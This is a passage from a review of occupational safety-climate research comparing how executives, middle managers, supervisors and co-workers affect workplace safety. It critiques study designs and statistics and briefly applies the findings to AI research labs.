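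The average scores seem to suggest the opposite. Organization-level climate averaged 3.69 and group-level climate 3.37, so workers generally rated top management higher than they rated their supervisors. If the differences followed a bell curve with the published averages and spreads, fewer than a quarter of the groups that deviated strongly from the organization-level climate would be above it.

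The two scales use different questions, which may explain some of the conflict. A score of 3.5 for investing "a lot of time and money in safety training" may not reflect the same priority as a score of 3.5 for reminding people to work safely. The researchers may have adjusted for this before counting the deviating groups, but they do not say so. The 84.2% is therefore a weak basis for claiming that supervisors usually care more about safety than executives do.

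### What could be wrong with the main finding

Zohar and Luria surveyed the workers before observing them, so what the observers saw could not have affected the workers' answers. But earlier events and differences in equipment could have, as in Zohar's study of 53 work groups. A crew that has worked carefully for years may give its supervisor some of the credit, even if someone else taught it those habits. The researchers controlled for the hazards of the plant as a whole, but that does not account for differences in equipment between crews.

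They also measured both climates in the same questionnaire. Executives may have shaped supervisors' priorities, but good supervisors may also have improved workers' opinion of top management. One supervisor would hardly change an average based on 110 workers. But a plant that had hired many good supervisors might get high scores at both levels even if its current executives had done nothing to earn them.

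The small number of plants weakens the first two mediation steps less than it weakens the results on variability. Organization-level climate had only 36 values, one for each plant, so a cautious analyst would set the threshold for F at about 4.1 rather than 3.9. The observed values of 12.7 and 41.1 are well above both thresholds. But 36 plants give an imprecise estimate of any direct effect of executives. All the plants belonged to one manufacturers' association and had agreed to take part, so companies indifferent to safety may have stayed out.

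Another problem concerns ICC(1), the share of the variation in individual answers that lies between units. Zohar and Luria report 0.22 for organization-level climate and 0.17 for group-level climate. These would mean that workers' plants explained more about their ratings of top management than their groups explained about their ratings of supervisors. The reported F values for differences between units should give the same figures through this formula, where k is the average number of people in a unit:

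ICC(1) = (F − 1) ÷ (F + k − 1)

For plants, F is 4.39 and k is about 110, which gives 0.03. For groups, F is 4.97 and k is about 9.9, which gives 0.29. The published standard deviations are another rough check, because they measure how much averages differed between units and how much answers differed within them.

| Source of the figure | Between plants (organization-level climate) | Between groups (group-level climate) |
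|---|---|---|
| Reported ICC(1) | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Calculated from the F values | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Estimated from the standard deviations | 0.16 | 0.33 |

At least some of the published figures must be wrong, but the article does not contain enough information to tell which. Both calculations show more variation between groups than between plants, the reverse of the reported pattern. If they are right, work-group membership mattered more than Zohar and Luria's figure suggests. The error does not overturn the three mediation steps, which do not depend on ICC(1), but it is a reason for other researchers to try to repeat the result with other data.

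Members of a crew do not always share a view of climate. In *Technostress, psychosocial safety climate, and worker well-being in automated manufacturing*, ICC(1) for crews was 0.00, so knowing someone's crew did not help predict their answers. But the questionnaire covered management's concern for psychological health, and crews have less reason to differ in their views of management than in their views of their own supervisors.

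### Later tests of the direct effect

Some later researchers found that only part of executives' influence came through supervisors. Gao, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *Multilevel Safety Climate and Safety Performance in the Construction Industry*, analyzed 1,030 questionnaires from workers at six construction sites in Vietnam. Top management's commitment had a total effect of 0.416 on safety performance, of which 0.091, or about a fifth, came through supervisors' expectations.

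This differs greatly from Zohar and Luria's result, but the measure of safety was much weaker. Workers rated their own performance, with statements such as "I use the correct safety procedures for carrying out my job", in the same questionnaire in which they rated top management. People who tend to answer favorably will rate both highly, which can look like a direct effect of executives on behavior.

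*Promoting Safety Compliance and Citizenship Behaviors* (2026) reports a similar result from a 2012 survey of 728 respondents at a tobacco plant in Saint Petersburg, which used Zohar and Luria's questions. Workers who rated top management highly also tended to rate their supervisor highly and to report that they followed the rules and helped others to work safely. Supervisor ratings accounted for only part of the relationship between top management ratings and reported behavior.

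All 728 people had the same top managers, so differences in how they rated those managers must have come from their jobs, their sources of information or their general outlook. The result helps explain how one person's opinions fit together, but it cannot show how behavior would differ if a plant had different executives. Zohar and Luria could make that comparison because they had 36 plants. The construction study has much the same weakness, since it covered only six sites and analyzed individual workers' answers.

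### An oil and gas company over two years

A study that follows work groups over time can give better evidence about the order of events. Heritage (2012), in *Lagged Relationships between a Multilevel Model of Safety Climate and Employee Safety*, surveyed an Australian oil and gas company in two successive years. The questionnaire had separate scales for managers, supervisors and co-workers, and asked people about their own injuries and near misses (incidents that could have caused harm but did not).

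Across 49 work groups, each extra point on the supervisor scale in the first year was associated with 45% fewer reported near misses in the second. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 2% to 69% fewer. Supervisor scores did not significantly predict injuries, which were rare. Heritage could compare manager scores across only nine facilities. Facilities with better scores tended to have fewer near misses (a correlation of −0.42), but nine are too few to distinguish this from chance. A significant result for supervisors but not for managers does not show that supervisors mattered more.

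Heritage then compared several models of how the levels might be connected. A model in which managers affected incidents only through supervisors and co-workers fitted the data better than one that added a direct path from managers to incidents overall. But the fit improved when Heritage added a direct path from managers to near misses alone, and that path held up in one of two further checks.

The theory requires manager ratings at the facility level, but the first-year data covered only 11 facilities, so Heritage had to average the ratings within each work group for these models. When Heritage kept the managers' scores at the facility level, the analysis could not estimate differences between facilities and gave only partial support for mediation. Heritage presents the findings as support for Zohar and Luria's model in another industry, but the evidence that supervisors matter is stronger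 than the evidence that executives influence staff through them.

### Co-workers

Workers also learn from each other what is acceptable, as Simard and Marchand's findings on shop-floor relationships suggested. Zohar and Luria left co-workers out of their questionnaire so that both scales would be about managers. If a supervisor's priorities affect people partly by changing what their teammates expect, a two-level study will attribute the whole effect to the supervisor.

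Brondino and Pasini (2012), in *Multilevel approach to organizational and group safety climate and safety performance*, added co-workers to the model. They surveyed 991 workers in 91 groups at five Italian manufacturing companies. Both the organization's and the supervisor's influence acted partly through co-workers' safety climate. Co-workers' climate also had a stronger relationship with safe behavior than the supervisor's climate did, especially with voluntary contributions to safety. This was true when they compared individuals and groups.

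In the Vietnamese construction study, Gao and colleagues found that care and communication among co-workers accounted for 0.243 of top management's total effect of 0.427, far more than supervisors did. Co-workers also accounted for most of the supervisors' own effect (0.268 of 0.438). A foreman who reminds one worker to clip on a harness may therefore affect several others, if that worker reminds them too.

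The oil and gas results were less consistent. Co-worker climate was the weakest predictor of near misses when Heritage averaged the answers within work groups, but the strongest when Heritage used each person's own view of their co-workers. In the individual analysis, it also accounted for part of the supervisor's influence. However, the people who rated their co-workers also reported the near misses, and someone who has just had one may well think less of the colleagues who were nearby.

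Heritage suggests that co-workers had little influence as a group because the company supervised its workers closely, and that they might matter more in less hierarchical workplaces. Many AI research teams are probably less hierarchical than an oil and gas crew. If Heritage is right, a researcher's sense of whether it is acceptable to hold up a project over a safety concern could come as much from co-workers as from the team lead. The team lead may still influence those co-workers, so a strong co-worker effect would not rule out a strong supervisor effect.

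### A larger test across firms

*When technology awakens willingness but stalls action* (Wei, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test, covering 183 Chinese firms and 667 teams in high-risk industries such as mining, chemicals and construction. The data were collected in three rounds, three months apart. In the first round, senior managers rated how much priority they gave safety over competing goals. In the second, heads of safety rated the firm's formal rules and safety technology, and employees rated their team's safety climate. In the third, employees reported their motivation and their participation in safety, including reporting hazards and stopping work.

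Different people rated the executives' priorities and the behavior, so general optimism cannot explain their relationship. The coefficient relating senior managers' priority for safety to participation was 0.24, but it fell to 0.03 and was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for formal rules, technology and team climate. Wei and colleagues thus agree with Zohar and Luria that executives' influence is mostly indirect, but they found that it runs through both team climate (about 0.10) and formal rules (about 0.07). The path through technology was not significant.

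Formal rules were most strongly related to participation when senior managers rated performance pressure at about 3.5 out of 5, and the relationship weakened at higher ratings. If the relationship is causal, executives cannot rely on written procedures to protect safety when pressure is highest.

Wei and colleagues found a pattern of differences between teams quite unlike what one would expect from supervisory discretion. Differences between firms accounted for about 60% of the variation in team climate and 72% of the variation in participation. They also split team climate into the firm's average and each team's departure from that average. The firm's average had a coefficient of 0.26 for participation, compared with 0.04 for a team's departure. A team's departure had no detectable relationship with motivation.

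Knowing someone's firm was therefore much more useful than knowing their team within it. The mix of industries may have contributed. A coal mine and a transport company differ in many ways that affect every team, and the controls for industry and risk may not remove all of these differences. The final sample also had fewer than four teams from each firm, so it shows only a limited amount about how teams within a firm differ.

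The team scale was also broader than Zohar and Luria's questions about "my direct supervisor". It measured the team's shared view of how high a priority safety is, which executives, supervisors and co-workers can all influence. A high average across a firm's teams might mean that its executives influence workers directly, or that they choose and train supervisors who all run their teams in much the same way.

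## How a chief executive's priorities pass down the ranks

Zohar and Luria measured only two ranks, top management and the direct supervisor. In a large company, middle managers stand between the two, and most workers rarely hear from the chief executive in person. *Safety in the C-Suite* (Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr, 2016) traced safety priorities from chief executives to frontline workers in 54 organizations in Saskatchewan, Canada. Its survey covered 229 members of top management teams, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 frontline employees, an average of about 4, 26 and 50 people per organization. The organizations had between 15 and 3,085 employees, and 43% were in the public sector (Tucker and Germain, 2017, *New Research*).

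### From the top team to the shop floor

Top managers rated the chief executive's commitment to safety, including whether the chief executive considers safety when setting production schedules. Supervisors rated top management, and frontline employees rated their supervisors and reported their own injuries.

*Leading to Safety* (Tucker, 2016) adds the chief executive's ethical leadership to the start of the chain. Top managers rated this too, answering questions such as whether the chief executive makes fair decisions and cares how people achieve their results.

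| Relationship | Who reported the first part | Who reported the second part |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's ethical leadership and commitment to safety | Top managers | Top managers |
| Chief executive's and top management's commitment to safety | Top managers | Supervisors |
| Top management's commitment and supervisors' support for safety | Supervisors | Frontline employees |
| Supervisors' support for safety and fewer injuries | Frontline employees | Frontline employees |

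All four relationships ran in the expected direction. The two in the middle are the most convincing because different people answered each set of questions. The link to injuries is weaker evidence because frontline employees reported both parts. The surveys also do not establish which came first, since a few accident-free years might make everyone from the top team down look more committed.

Tucker and Germain conclude that chief executives' direct influence is mainly on their inner circle, whose members then influence the managers below them. They contrast this with the "romance of leadership", the belief that the charisma of the person at the top determines how well an organization performs. The surveys had no separate category for middle managers, so the research cannot show how much a chief executive's priorities weaken at that level.

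### Safety in top managers' reviews

In a separate analysis, Tucker and his co-authors found that when top managers' performance reviews covered safety, their support for safety was strong even if the chief executive scored poorly on ethical leadership.

Chief executives can influence senior managers' priorities because they usually conduct those managers' performance reviews. In Tucker's 2013–14 survey of 46 chief executives and other heads of organizations, 64% said they included safety when evaluating senior managers, and 24% said they did not. A chief executive may include safety out of concern for workers or because injuries are expensive, but either way senior managers have a reason to attend to it.

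A smaller comparison covered 31 organizations over two successive years. Those whose senior managers reported safety reviews in the first year also tended to have fewer lost-time injuries (injuries that keep someone off work) in the second, with a correlation of −0.42. The correlation was −0.35 for the chief executive's commitment and −0.24 for supervisors' commitment. Only the correlation for reviews was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but 31 organizations are too few to establish that reviews matter more than either kind of commitment.

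The criteria used in managers' performance reviews also matter. Some of the chief executives judged senior managers by the number of injuries or near misses, and others by conduct such as taking part in safety committees. A manager judged by the number of near misses has a reason to avoid hearing about them. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026), a review of 80 studies, similarly reports that tying chief executives' pay to safety figures sometimes leads to underreporting. By inference, an AI lab that marked research managers down for each reported incident could expect fewer reports, even if the number of incidents did not fall.

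### The supervisor's own boss

A supervisor usually answers to a middle manager rather than to the chief executive. *The effects of leadership dimensions, safety climate, and assigned priorities* (Zohar, 2002) examined how superiors' priorities affect a supervisor's influence on safety. Zohar compared leadership styles with later minor injuries in 42 work groups, and split each group's members into two samples so that different people rated leadership and climate.

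Transformational leadership, the inspiring and personal style that Zohar and Luria later studied in gatekeepers, predicted the injury rate. So did constructive leadership, which means setting goals and rewarding people for reaching them. Corrective leadership, which means watching for errors and stepping in, predicted injuries only indirectly and under certain conditions. The relationship between leadership style and injuries depended on how much priority higher superiors gave to safety.

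A plausible explanation is that a supervisor who watches for errors has to decide which errors matter. If the boss asks every morning about output and never about machine guards, the supervisor will learn to spot slow work. If the boss asked about safety instead, the same vigilance could prevent injuries. So leadership training for supervisors may do little for safety if the managers above them want something else. Zohar's (2002) experiment, *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, therefore involved the supervisors' section managers as well.

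### How a priority weakens on the way down

A chief executive's priority can weaken considerably over three ranks, even if every manager listens to their own boss. Suppose everyone at Cedar, an invented manufacturer, would delay a shipment by up to 2 days to finish a safety test. After a near miss, the chief executive decides to accept a delay of up to 10 days. Each manager below then moves part of the way from 2 days toward the limit their own boss now seems to want.

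| | Each moves 90% of the way | Each moves 70% of the way | Each moves 50% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Vice president | 9.2 | 7.6 | 6 |
| Plant manager | 8.5 | 5.9 | 4 |
| Supervisor | 7.8 | 4.7 | 3 |

Each manager in the middle column adopts most of what their boss wants, but the supervisor still ends up willing to wait less than half as long as the chief executive. The supervisor's crew might reasonably conclude that the new policy was mostly talk, and the chief executive might reasonably blame the supervisor.

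One reluctant manager can block nearly all of a chief executive's change in priorities. Suppose the plant manager earns a bonus for shipping on time and moves only 10% of the way toward the vice president's limit of 7.6 days. The plant manager's limit is then about 2.6 days, and even a supervisor who follows the plant manager perfectly will have the same limit. Cedar could spend a great deal on training supervisors without discovering that the plant manager is the cause.

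Priorities get lost between ranks, although not necessarily in equal steps. In the 124 organizations covered by MIT Sloan Management Review's *No One Knows Your Strategy*, only 28% of the executives and middle managers responsible for carrying out strategy could list three of their company's strategic priorities. Managers lower down did worse, but the sharp drop came nearer the top than the frontline. These were general business priorities, and managers may remember a safety rule better than a strategy document, but it would still be a mistake to look for the loss only among frontline supervisors.

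### Are executives as important as supervisors?

The best evidence for this comes from Tucker's report for WorkSafe Saskatchewan. Between 2012 and 2015, he and his colleagues collected nearly 13,000 employee surveys from 102 organizations, including the 54 in the journal article. The table shows the correlations between commitment to safety at three ranks and employees' safety compliance, or how closely they follow safety rules and procedures.

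| Whose commitment | Who rated it | Compliance in 102 organizations | Compliance a year later in 31 organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Senior managers | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Top management | Employees | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Supervisors | Employees | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Employees, about a third of whom were supervisors themselves in the two later rounds, also rated their own compliance. The figures in the first column are higher for managers closer to the work, but this isn't reliable evidence that those managers have more influence. The chief executive's figure compares answers from two groups of people, while the other two compare answers from one group, which tends to push them up.

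The chief executive's score was also less precise, because it averaged the views of fewer than five senior managers per survey, compared with about 90 employees for the other scores. Such random error tends to make a correlation smaller. Comparing top management with supervisors is fairer, since the same employees rated both, and those two correlations differ by only 0.02. A rough estimate from the published correlations, holding the other rating constant, is a correlation with compliance of about 0.32 for top management and 0.40 for supervisors. Neither set of ratings therefore makes the other redundant.

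The correlations a year later are limited evidence that managers affected compliance, because Tucker did not control for its earlier level. Compliance was fairly stable from one year to the next (a correlation of 0.68), so organizations that already had careful workers and committed managers would produce similar figures even if the managers had no further effect. With 31 organizations, the margin of error for the chief executive's correlation of 0.53 runs from about 0.2 to 0.7, so the three figures are statistically indistinguishable.

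In the 102 organizations, no rank's commitment to safety was related to minor injuries. Greater commitment did go with fewer lost-time injuries, which Tucker asked about in 65 of the organizations. The correlations were −0.33 for the chief executive, −0.54 for top management and −0.47 for supervisors.

In organizations with several locations, Tucker told employees to rate the top management of their own location if it had at least two levels of management. Some of the scores for top management therefore describe site managers, who would count as middle managers in this report. Most of the organizations had also signed a safety leadership charter, so the results may not apply to companies whose executives have little interest in safety.

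### A rough test for shortcuts

If chief executives influenced workers only through top management and then supervisors, the correlations should shrink along the way much as the delay did at Cedar. In a simple chain, multiplying the correlations between neighboring steps gives the expected correlation between the ends. The figures for the 102 organizations can be checked against this:

- The chief executive's commitment correlates at 0.48 with top management's, which correlates at 0.72 with supervisors'. The expected correlation between the chief executive and supervisors is 0.48 × 0.72, or 0.35. The actual figure is 0.36.
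- Supervisors' commitment correlates at 0.63 with compliance. The expected correlation between the chief executive and compliance is 0.48 × 0.72 × 0.63, or 0.22. The actual figure is 0.42.

The chain fits very well down to the supervisors, but the chief executive's commitment is related to workers' compliance almost twice as strongly as the chain predicts. Chief executives may affect workers in ways that do not depend on supervisors. The type of work could also explain the difference, because the dangers of construction may make both chief executives and workers more careful. In 2013–14, building firms averaged 3.96 out of 5 for safety climate, compared with 3.42 for government bodies.

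### The fire departments again

In the first wave of the U.S. fire department surveys, each additional point of supervisors' support was associated with a larger reduction in the odds of injury (odds ratio 0.95) than each additional point of management's commitment (odds ratio 0.98).

In *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes*, which uses 100-point scales, departments' management scores varied much more (a standard deviation of 9.3 points) than their supervisor scores (4.3). A score one standard deviation higher went with about 17% lower odds of injury for management and 20% lower odds for supervisors. Rounding in the published odds ratios could account for this small gap.

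In the second wave, the same calculation gives about 18% for management and 4% for supervisors, and the supervisor result could easily be due to chance. The odds ratio of 0.90 for management in volunteer departments comes from only 25 departments with 34 injured people in total.

The results for management and supervisors are both uncertain. The first-wave result for management disappeared when the researchers controlled for whether a department was career or volunteer. Volunteer departments gave management higher scores and had fewer injuries, perhaps because volunteers spend less time on duty. The supervisor result for career departments disappeared when the researchers left out departments with low response rates.

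The analysis also averages the scores of all the supervisors in a department. A department with an excellent captain and a careless one gets a middling score, although their crews may have very different injury rates. The surveys therefore allow comparisons between departments with better or worse supervisors overall, but not between crews in the same department, which would help separate a supervisor's influence from the chief's.

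### Ethical conduct in offices, shops and factories

Mayer, Kuenzi and colleagues (2009) tested a similar chain for ethical leadership. They studied 195 departments in 160 organizations in the southeastern United States, including technology, insurance and financial companies, shops and factories. In each department, employees rated top management and their department manager on the same ten statements, including one about setting a good ethical example. They also looked at misconduct, such as taking property or arriving late without permission, and at how willingly employees helped each other.

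When the same employees rated both levels, the coefficient relating top management's ethical leadership to the department manager's was 0.72. The two were still related, but the coefficient fell to 0.36, when the researchers took the top management ratings from a random half of each department's employees and the manager ratings from the other half. Much of the apparent relationship may therefore have come from having the same people rate both levels, although smaller samples also make averages less reliable.

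Mayer and colleagues conclude that top management influences employees entirely through department managers. Three of their four comparisons fit this. With the department manager's leadership held constant, top management had no significant relationship with misconduct, as reported by either employees or managers, or with helping as rated by managers. For helping as rated by employees, however, top management's coefficient was still 0.28, slightly higher than the department manager's 0.23. The statistical test behind their conclusion shows that top management has an indirect effect through department managers, but it does not rule out a direct effect.

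Hansen, Alge and colleagues (2012), in *Ethical Leadership*, argue that which leader matters most depends on whom employees' behavior is directed at. Mayer and colleagues had measured conduct within the department, where the department manager naturally matters most. Hansen and colleagues instead surveyed 201 employees of a waste management company three times, three to four weeks apart, and asked how committed they felt to the company and to their supervisor.

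Ethical leadership at the top was related to employees' commitment both directly and through supervisors. Commitment to the company depended more on top leaders, while commitment to the supervisor depended more on the supervisor. Commitment is a feeling, so these findings don't show whether employees act safely. If the pattern extends to safety, supervisors should have more influence on whether someone follows a procedure today, and executives on whether that person trusts the company enough to report a serious problem to it.

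### Executives who want both safety and speed

The same executives ask for both safety and output, and workers receive both messages. In *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources*, Ghezzi, Probst and colleagues (2020) measured the two messages separately among 1,375 employees of 33 small and medium-sized organizations. Employees completed a safety climate questionnaire and answered questions about production pressure, such as whether production is the organization's main focus and everything else is secondary. They also reported how often they took risks, for example by ignoring safety regulations.

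The two climates had no significant correlation with each other, so an organization could score high on both. Each was measured on a seven-point scale, and risky behavior was measured from 1 to 5. An extra point of safety climate was associated with 0.20 points less risky behavior, and an extra point of production pressure with 0.44 points more. If these associations are causal, an executive who raised both climates by one point would leave workers taking more risks.

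A good safety climate reduced the effects of production pressure and of a heavy personal workload, so safety efforts still help under these conditions, though they may not be enough. An executive who sees a high safety score could also miss the problem if nobody asks about pressure.

Together, the two climates accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in risky behavior between organizations. But only 19% of the total variation was between organizations, so the climates accounted for about 13% of the total. Ghezzi and colleagues did not measure supervisors, who may have caused some of the remaining differences and may have passed on much of the company's pressure. Employees rated both the climates and their own behavior, which makes the relationships less certain.

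### What reaches workers without supervisors

Executives can affect safety without persuading supervisors, because they control many of the conditions in which everyone works. In its review, Lloyd's Register Foundation distinguishes senior managers' direct influence, through resources and enforcement, from their indirect influence on trust and motivation. The evidence is limited because only one of the 80 studies was a randomized trial, and the review was not designed to compare senior managers with supervisors.

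Budgets are the clearest example of how a chief executive's priorities reach the front line. If the company cancels a training course or postpones a repair, even a safety-minded supervisor is left with untrained workers or a faulty machine. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared U.S. injury records with companies' financial results and found higher injury rates in firms that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts than in firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) puts the difference at roughly 12%.

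The higher injury rates coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and safety oversight. A frontline supervisor has little reason to care whether the company beats a forecast by a cent, so the pressure almost certainly started higher up. Injury rates were also higher in firms with cash-flow pressure or increased debt, according to research by Cohn and Wardlaw described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

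When executives freeze hiring, a crew can end up short-staffed no matter how much its supervisor cares about safety. Executives also decide how many safety specialists to employ and whether those specialists have the power to stop work.

When a chief executive announces a delivery date to customers, it becomes a deadline for everyone. A supervisor can ask for more time but usually can't move the date. Qian, Balaji and colleagues (2024), in *Better safe than sorry*, studied large U.S. companies from 2002 to 2011 and found more injuries under chief executives who focused on achieving gains than under those who focused on avoiding losses. They attribute this to the aggressive workloads that gain-focused chief executives impose. Supervisors may have passed on some of that pressure, so the study is stronger evidence that chief executives influence safety than that they do so without going through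 supervisors.

A chief executive's background may also matter. Claims Journal (2026) describes research in which companies had about 24% fewer injuries if their chief executives had grown up amid severe disasters such as floods or earthquakes. The researchers suggest that these chief executives care more about others and invest more in safety. A company's injury record cannot affect what its chief executive lived through as a child, which removes one common objection to such comparisons. But boards at companies that already take safety seriously may prefer such candidates.

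Promotion rules can also reach staff directly if executives publish them and apply them across the company. One question in the Saskatchewan surveys was whether chief executives consider people's safety behavior when promoting or moving them.

Dismissals need even less explanation from a supervisor. Mayer and colleagues point out that people learn from rewards and punishments they see or hear about, as well as from their own. If a company fires an engineer for hiding a failed test, or fires the one who reported it, colleagues in other teams will probably hear within days. But executives seldom give the full reasons for a dismissal, so staff may turn to their supervisor and co-workers to work out what it meant.

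## Experiments that changed supervisors or executives

It is hard to tell from surveys whether good supervisors make crews safer, because they often work where there are also careful workers, newer equipment and committed executives. An experiment can separate these influences. If researchers randomly choose half of a company's supervisors and change only how they behave, the two groups should be similar at the start, apart from chance differences. Both groups also work under the same chief executive and policies, so any later difference between them probably comes from the supervisors. To test executives the same way, researchers need to change what executives do in a randomly chosen half of many companies.

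Most of the experiments with supervisors improved safety or safety climate. The randomized trials that sent executives to the front line did not, on average, and one of them made matters slightly worse. These results don't establish that supervisors matter more, because the experiments changed very different things for supervisors than for executives.

### Two feedback sessions in a metalworking plant

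Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, ran an experiment in the manufacturing division of a company that builds steel and aluminum sections for large metal structures. The division had 364 workers in 26 teams, each with its own supervisor. The researchers randomly chose 13 supervisors to receive feedback, and the other 13 served as a control group.

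The feedback concerned what workers heard, which may differ from what the supervisor meant. A supervisor who talks about the schedule for five minutes and ends with "and be careful" may think the conversation was about safety. Students phoned workers at random times of the day and asked about their latest conversation with their supervisor. The workers rated how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to the supervisor, from 1 (low or none) to 3 (high).

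Once seven to nine members of a team had answered, a supervisor in the feedback group saw the team's averages as three bars on a graph, along with the average for the other supervisors receiving feedback. The supervisor then chose a target for each bar. Each supervisor had two of these 30- to 45-minute sessions, six weeks apart. The graduate students who ran them had about an hour's training and gave no advice about which targets to choose.

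Workers filled out a questionnaire six to eight weeks before the 12-week program and again six to eight weeks after it. The questionnaire included the 16 questions about the direct supervisor that Zohar and Luria had used in their 36 plants. Two outside safety consultants audited every team's area without knowing which supervisors had received feedback. They scored only hazards the team could control, so a supervisor did not lose points for a machine that only senior managers could replace.

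| Measure (scale) | Feedback group, before and after | Control group, before and after | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety messages heard (1–3) | 1.84 to 2.78 | 1.68 to 1.89 | +0.73 |
| Speed messages heard (1–3) | 2.27 to 1.41 | 2.38 to 2.32 | −0.80 |
| Group-level safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 to 3.93 | 3.19 to 3.29 | +0.51 |
| Workers' own safe behavior (1–5) | 2.81 to 3.20 | 2.75 to 2.93 | +0.21 |
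| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 to 2.37 | 2.73 to 2.64 | −0.29 |
| Safety audit (1–10) | 6.01 to 7.79 | 6.23 to 6.09 | +1.92 |

The last column subtracts the control group's change from the feedback group's, which removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole plant, such as a busy season or the announcement of the project. For climate, the result is (3.93 − 3.32) − (3.29 − 3.19), or 0.51. That is about 0.7 of a standard deviation in workers' answers, a large difference given that it took about an hour of each supervisor's time.

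The audits are valuable because workers who knew about the project might have rated their supervisor more generously, while the auditors had no such reason to favor one group. However, the audit result is less certain than the climate result. Its F value was 4.41, barely above the significance threshold of about 4.3 for a comparison of 26 teams, while the F value for climate was 57.

The share of variation in safety climate answers that lies between teams, known as ICC(1), rose from 0.14 to 0.20, as one would expect if half the supervisors changed and the other half stayed much the same.

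The supervisors also emphasized speed less, and their workers reported a lighter workload. Zohar and Polachek had predicted this, reasoning that a supervisor who takes safety seriously will push less hard for output when the two conflict. But they did not report how much the teams produced, so the supervisors may have made the same work safer or accepted a slower pace that executives would not tolerate for long.

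The published scores for teamwork messages before the feedback cannot be right as described, because both groups' averages were below 1, the lowest answer on the scale. The safety and speed figures do not have this problem.

### How far the result goes

The trial took place in one company, and its random assignment was imperfect. One supervisor chosen for feedback declined because they were about to retire, so the researchers moved that team to the control group and randomly picked another as a replacement. The swap removed the only unwilling supervisor from the feedback group, but one change among 26 teams is unlikely to have produced the whole result.

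The control group was partly exposed to the intervention as well, because its workers received the same phone calls and its supervisors could talk to colleagues who were getting feedback. Zohar and Polachek think this exposure explains why the control workers also reported safer behavior by the end. If so, the feedback had a somewhat larger effect than the trial showed.

It is not known how long the improvement lasted. The researchers had planned to return after a year but had to cancel when the company changed owners. They had only weak evidence, from casual conversations, that at least some participants had kept up the change.

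Senior management was also involved, which is the most important detail for comparing levels. The head of manufacturing, a member of the senior management team, called the opening meeting and attended it with the supervisors, who heard that management supported the project and wanted to narrow the gap between the company's safety policy and shop-floor practice. Supervisors in both groups heard this, so it cannot by itself explain why only one group improved so much. But the feedback may have worked because supervisors knew their boss wanted it to.

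The trial is therefore good evidence that supervisors can improve group-level climate while company policy stays the same. It does not show that they can do so against executives' wishes, or how much would have changed if the executives had changed instead.

### Earlier experiments with supervisors

In his 2002 trial, Zohar gave supervisors weekly feedback on the share of their interactions with workers that the workers reported were about safety. Section managers saw the same figures and told the supervisors that safety was a high priority. That share rose from 9% to a steady 58%. Minor injuries fell and safety climate improved in the 18 groups whose supervisors took part, while neither changed in 18 control groups.

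The drop in injuries makes this trial especially useful, since Zohar and Polachek did not count injuries. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022), a systematic review, found ten studies of programs aimed at safety climate, norms or culture, and Zohar's was the only randomized trial among them. But it changed two ranks at once. Supervisors in the program got a new source of information and their bosses began to ask about safety, so the trial does not show how much each change contributed.

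Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, then also involved senior managers. In three plants, supervisors and section managers received figures every two weeks for three months. Each section manager told the supervisors how they ranked against each other and set goals with them. Senior managers received summaries that compared supervisors' conduct with workers' behavior and reported that production had not suffered.

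| Plant | Interactions that concerned safety, before and after | Unsafe behavior, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Oil refinery, refining section | 35% to 70% | 20% to nearly zero |
| Oil refinery, canning and distribution | 25% to 65% | 30% to nearly zero |
| Pasta and baked goods | 54% to 68% | 16% to nearly zero |
| Milk products | 15% to nearly 50% | Nearly 30% afterward |

None of the plants had a control group, so a new safety officer, a recent scare or the presence of observers could account for some of the improvement. The timing still suggests that the feedback had some effect. At the refinery and the dairy, supervisors kept talking about safety more often for four months after the feedback ended. Zohar and Luria attribute this to managers coming to treat safety as part of a supervisor's job, but they did not test this directly.

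Differences between the plants also suggest that the people above the supervisors mattered. At the baked goods plant, more than half of the reported interactions already concerned safety before the program began. A multinational known for emphasizing safety had recently become the majority shareholder, and the plant had spent months trying to meet its standards. At the dairy, where the results were weakest, managers preferred gradual change and put less pressure on supervisors. They had also asked for the program to cover product quality, and supervisors talked about quality more than safety throughout. Three plants in different lines of business are too few to establish the cause, but the pattern is what one would expect if supervisors emphasize safety about as much as their managers press them to.

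Workers at the dairy also kept propping open doors that were supposed to stay shut, and doors were still open in about 40% of observations at the end of the experiment. A driver who obeyed the rule had to stop the forklift twice at every doorway. Talk from a supervisor had less effect where the safe method was a constant nuisance.

Kines and colleagues (2010) applied the method on Danish construction sites, where workers reported that only 6% to 16% of their conversations with the foreman touched on safety. According to a case study by EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, the researchers worked through foremen partly because this was more feasible and gave tighter control over what influences workers. The foremen of two work gangs received coaching and feedback every two weeks, and three other gangs served as controls.

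Safety conditions improved at both coached gangs' sites, by 7% and 12%, mostly because of better access ways, railings and covers over openings. The control gangs showed no significant trend. Workers' opinions changed less: only one coached gang gave better answers on safety climate, and only on attention to safety. With only two coached gangs and no random assignment, one unusually keen foreman could greatly affect the result.

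### Newer programs

Classroom training takes less effort than phoning workers for weeks. *Foremen's intervention to prevent falls and increase safety communication* (2016) describes an eight-hour course for 84 foremen in home construction. Foremen and their crews both reported better knowledge, behavior and communication afterward, and the gains were still there six months later. That follow-up is longer than Zohar and Polachek could manage with their teams, but the study compared the same people's answers before and after a course they knew was meant to help.

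Mullen and Kelloway tested a one-day course for leaders in Canadian health care against a control group. According to Schwatka et al. (2019), who summarize the study, the trained leaders became more confident about promoting safety and more inclined to do so, and their employees noticed better safety leadership.

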